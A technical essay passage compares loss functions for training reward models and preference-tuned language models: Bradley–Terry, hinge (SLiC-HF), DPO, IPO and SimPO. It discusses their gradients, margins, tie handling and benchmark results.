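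They also adjusted the model for how people answer. If a contractor called two clips equally good, the loss counted half a vote for each. They assumed a 10 per cent chance that the contractor answered at random, because people make some mistakes however obvious the right answer is. This keeps the predicted probability between 5 and 95 per cent. They rescaled the reward to a mean of zero and a constant spread before training on it, because comparisons don't fix its level.

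The Bradley–Terry loss has since become standard for language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls it the canonical way to implement a reward model, and *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls it the default. But according to *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on video generation, the standard loss often gives tied pairs sizeable reward gaps. The paper keeps those gaps near zero by using a version of the Bradley–Terry model with a separate probability for a tie. The hinge loss handles ties no better than the standard loss, because if a tie counts as half a vote each way, every gap between −1 and 1 gives the same loss.

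### Training a language model with a hinge

RLHF's second stage is expensive. It keeps a reward network and a value network in memory, each perhaps as large as the language model itself, and it has to generate text throughout training. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, dropped this stage and applied a hinge loss to the language model's own probabilities. For a preferred text y⁺ and a rejected text y⁻, the loss is

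max(0, δ − log P(y⁺) + log P(y⁻)) − λ log P(y_ref).

With δ = 1, the value they used, the first term is zero once the preferred text is about 2.7 times as likely as the rejected one. The second term trains the model to keep producing a reference text y_ref, which stops it drifting too far from the original model.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts. In the better version, the model writes eight summaries of each post, a separate ranking model picks winners and losers among them, and the first model trains on those pairs with the hinge loss. Raters preferred the resulting summaries to those of an earlier RLHF model by 66 per cent to 34, although the RLHF model had 6 billion parameters and the new model had 770 million. When a reward model that scores one summary at a time chose the pairs, the split was 56 to 44, which was not statistically significant. The new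 summaries were slightly longer, but the win rates were similar after controlling for length.

This result shows that a hinge loss can compete with full RLHF, but it doesn't show that the hinge was responsible. The two systems differed in size, design and training data. A few months earlier or later, a logistic loss could have had the same role: direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, also trains the language model directly on pairs. DPO defines an answer's reward as

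τ × log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

which measures how much more likely the trained model makes the answer than the reference model did, and puts the difference between two answers into the Bradley–Terry loss.

### What happens to pairs that are already right

Language-model datasets usually contain each pair of answers once, with one label. A flexible model can fit every label, so each pair behaves like the bottom row of the first table. The logistic loss keeps widening the gap indefinitely, while the hinge and squared losses stop once it reaches 1.

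In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), which uses the squared loss. They object that both RLHF and DPO assume a single reward per answer can represent preferences between pairs. According to Tang and colleagues, when that assumption is false, the squared loss learns a score for each answer that equals, up to a constant and a scale factor, the share of comparisons the answer would win against a randomly drawn answer.

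In an example from the IPO work, a model chooses among three answers that are equally likely under the reference model. In the dataset, answer 1 beats answers 2 and 3, and answer 2 beats answer 3. With τ = 1, the squared loss settles at probabilities of 56, 29 and 15 per cent. The hinge loss, starting from the reference model, stops at 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The logistic loss keeps moving towards 100 per cent for answer 1 whatever τ is, even though τ is supposed to keep the model close to the reference.

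The push weakens as the gap grows, though. If each unit of training widens a pair's gap by the slope of the loss, the gap under the logistic loss reaches 5 after about 150 units and 10 after about 22,000. Tang and colleagues note that real preferences are almost never this consistent, and that the logistic loss works reasonably well in practice.

DPO, IPO and SLiC can be written as one family of methods. Let ρ be log(π/π_ref) for the preferred answer minus log(π/π_ref) for the rejected one. Each method minimises the average of f(τρ) for some function f and constant τ. The logistic function gives DPO, the squared function gives IPO, and the hinge gives SLiC, the method behind SLiC-HF, without its extra term. Other classification losses, such as the exponential, give further methods.

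The shape of f also affects how strongly τ keeps the model near the reference. When ρ is small, any smooth f behaves like a squared loss with effective strength τ × |f″(0)/f′(0)|. The ratio |f″(0)/f′(0)| is 1 for the squared loss and one half for the logistic loss, so DPO, which uses the logistic loss, needs about twice the τ of the squared loss to stay equally close to the reference model. This calculation doesn't apply to the hinge, which has no curvature at zero.

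### A margin inside the logistic loss

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, kept the logistic loss but added a target margin γ:

log(1 + exp(γ − m)).

This is Gimpel and Smith's softmax-margin loss for two options. With γ = 1, a 70 per cent majority produces a gap of 1.43 instead of 0.85. As with route choices, the margin widens the gaps, but they still grow with the size of the majority.

SimPO also changes the reward to a constant times the average log probability per token (a word or part of a word). Meng and colleagues made this change because they found that in almost half of the training pairs that DPO's reward ranked correctly, the preferred answer still had a lower average log probability than the rejected one.

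They tested each change separately on two versions of Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter language model. They measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 questions with those of a fixed opponent, with a correction for the advantage of long answers. Adding the margin raised the win rate from 16.8 to 21.5 per cent for one version and from 30.9 to 32.1 per cent for the other. Length averaging had a larger effect, since removing it alone cut the win rates to 11.9 and 19.1 per cent.

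As the margin γ grew, the model ranked more unseen pairs correctly, but its win rate rose and then fell. Meng and colleagues suspect a trade-off between learning the reward accurately and keeping the model's probabilities well calibrated.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) criticises the margin for continuing to push on pairs that the model already ranks correctly, whether or not the preferred answer is true. The margin does strengthen this push. At a gap of 1, the derivative of the plain logistic loss is 27 per cent of its maximum size, compared with 50 per cent for the version with γ = 1. This doesn't by itself show that the model gets more facts wrong.

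Some other "margin" losses use the margin as a weight rather than a target gap. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) multiplies each pair's Bradley–Terry loss by a margin of 1, 3 or 10, depending on how much better the preferred answer is. A pair with a margin of 10 counts as much as ten pairs with a margin of 1, but if 70 per cent of raters agree on the preferred answer, the reward gap that minimises the loss is still 0.85.

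### Changing only the loss

The cleanest comparison of reward models comes from Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*. They trained the same model, Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters, on the same 80,000 pairs with eight different losses. They then scored each version on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model prefers the better of two answers. The table gives the main results:

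| Loss | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley–Terry | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| Hinge | 93.3 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 92.6 | 96.3 |
| Squared, with a margin | 92.3 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 93.3 | 96.7 |
| Separate scoring | 87.6 | 74.9 | 87.3 | 94.0 | 94.5 |

The hinge loss scored half a point lower than the Bradley–Terry loss overall but slightly higher on safety and reasoning. The overall gap is small, equal to the gain in the Bradley–Terry model's score when Liu and colleagues removed about 5,000 training pairs whose prompts might overlap with the benchmark. The choice of data mattered much more than the choice of loss. The same model, trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on a widely used collection of about 700,000 pairs, had scored 88.1.

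Only the loss in the last row did badly. It trains the model to label each answer good or bad on its own, ignoring the gap between the two. The losses that used the gap all scored between 92.3 and 93.8, so comparing the two answers mattered far more than the exact shape of the loss.

RewardBench has also become too easy for its scores to distinguish strong models well. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares the 2024 model, built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, with a successor built on a model of the same size. The RewardBench score rose from 92.5 to 96.4, while the average over seven benchmarks rose from 70.1 to 85.8. Two losses that differ by half a point on RewardBench could therefore differ by more on other benchmarks, in either direction.

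Meng and colleagues compared methods that train the language model directly, tuning each one. Their main table mixes changes in the loss with changes in the reward, but it contains two pairs of methods that differ only in the shape of the loss. SLiC-HF and a method called CPO both use the model's log probability as the reward and add the same supervised term, and CPO replaces the hinge with a logistic curve. DPO and IPO both measure probabilities against a reference model. The length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rates, in per cent, were:

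| Method | Loss | Mistral, base | Mistral, instruct | Llama 3, base | Llama 3, instruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SLiC-HF | hinge | 10.9 | 24.1 | 12.3 | 26.9 |
| CPO | logistic | 9.8 | 23.8 | 10.8 | 28.9 |
| DPO | logistic | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| IPO | squared | 11.8 | 20.3 | 14.4 | 35.6 |

The hinge loss beat its logistic counterpart in three of four comparisons, by 0.3 to 1.5 points, and lost the other by 2.0. With 805 questions, a win rate near 25 per cent has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so this is a tie. On Arena-Hard, a second benchmark of 500 technical problems, the hinge and logistic losses each won twice. The squared loss trailed the logistic loss in all four columns, by 3.3 to 6.5 points. The largest differences in the table are between the upper pair and the lower pair, and they come from the reward rather than the loss.

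Tang and colleagues ran the most careful comparison of the losses themselves. They trained models to summarise text with each loss in their family, over a wide range of τ, and saved ten checkpoints from every run. A separate preference model with 11 billion parameters served as the ground truth for quality. For every loss, quality first rose as the model moved away from its starting point, then fell as it overfitted. Peak quality was about the same for each loss and came at a similar distance from the start. The best τ was around 1 for the squared loss and around 10 for most of the others. In a second test, a different language model judged 2,000 summaries, and the losses again performed about equally.

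Tang and colleagues found no disadvantage for the squared loss, but Meng and colleagues found that it did worse. The tasks differed, and Tang and colleagues compared the best checkpoints over a sweep of τ, so the squared loss may be harder to tune for general chat. In both studies, the hinge loss roughly ties with the logistic loss or does slightly worse. The 2025 experiment by Patel and colleagues on recovering a toxicity reward from pairs of texts fits this pattern, since margin and MaxEnt rewards each did better on some measures.

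### Do the reasons for using a hinge hold up?

Supporters of the hinge loss say its main advantage is bounded updates on settled pairs. The three-answer example shows that this advantage is real when labels never conflict. But in Tang and colleagues' experiments, the logistic loss reached the same quality with a suitable τ and a well-chosen stopping point. Bounded updates also didn't keep SLiC-HF stable when Zhao and colleagues applied the hinge loss directly to human comparisons involving text from other models. The summaries kept getting longer throughout training.

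The hinge loss does not resist overfitting in general, and it is not especially robust to badly wrong labels. In Tang and colleagues' tests, quality peaked and then fell with the hinge loss, as it did with every other loss. If a label is mistaken and the model puts the rejected answer ahead by 6, the hinge and plain logistic losses both pull the model towards the wrong answer with a gradient of about 1, and the squared loss does so with a gradient of 14. Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers reduces the logistic loss's gradient to only 0.04, so an explicit model of rater error protects better here than a margin does.

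Simplicity was a strong argument for SLiC-HF over full RLHF, but this simplicity came from dropping the reinforcement learning stage, not from the hinge loss. DPO also drops that stage but uses a logistic loss, and either loss takes one line of code.

Convenience was a better reason to use the hinge loss in the ranking support vector machine. Joachims showed that training one is the same as training an ordinary support vector machine on the differences between two pages' features, so he could adapt an existing program, SVM-light, to do it. Neural networks don't need that program, since gradient descent can train them with either loss.
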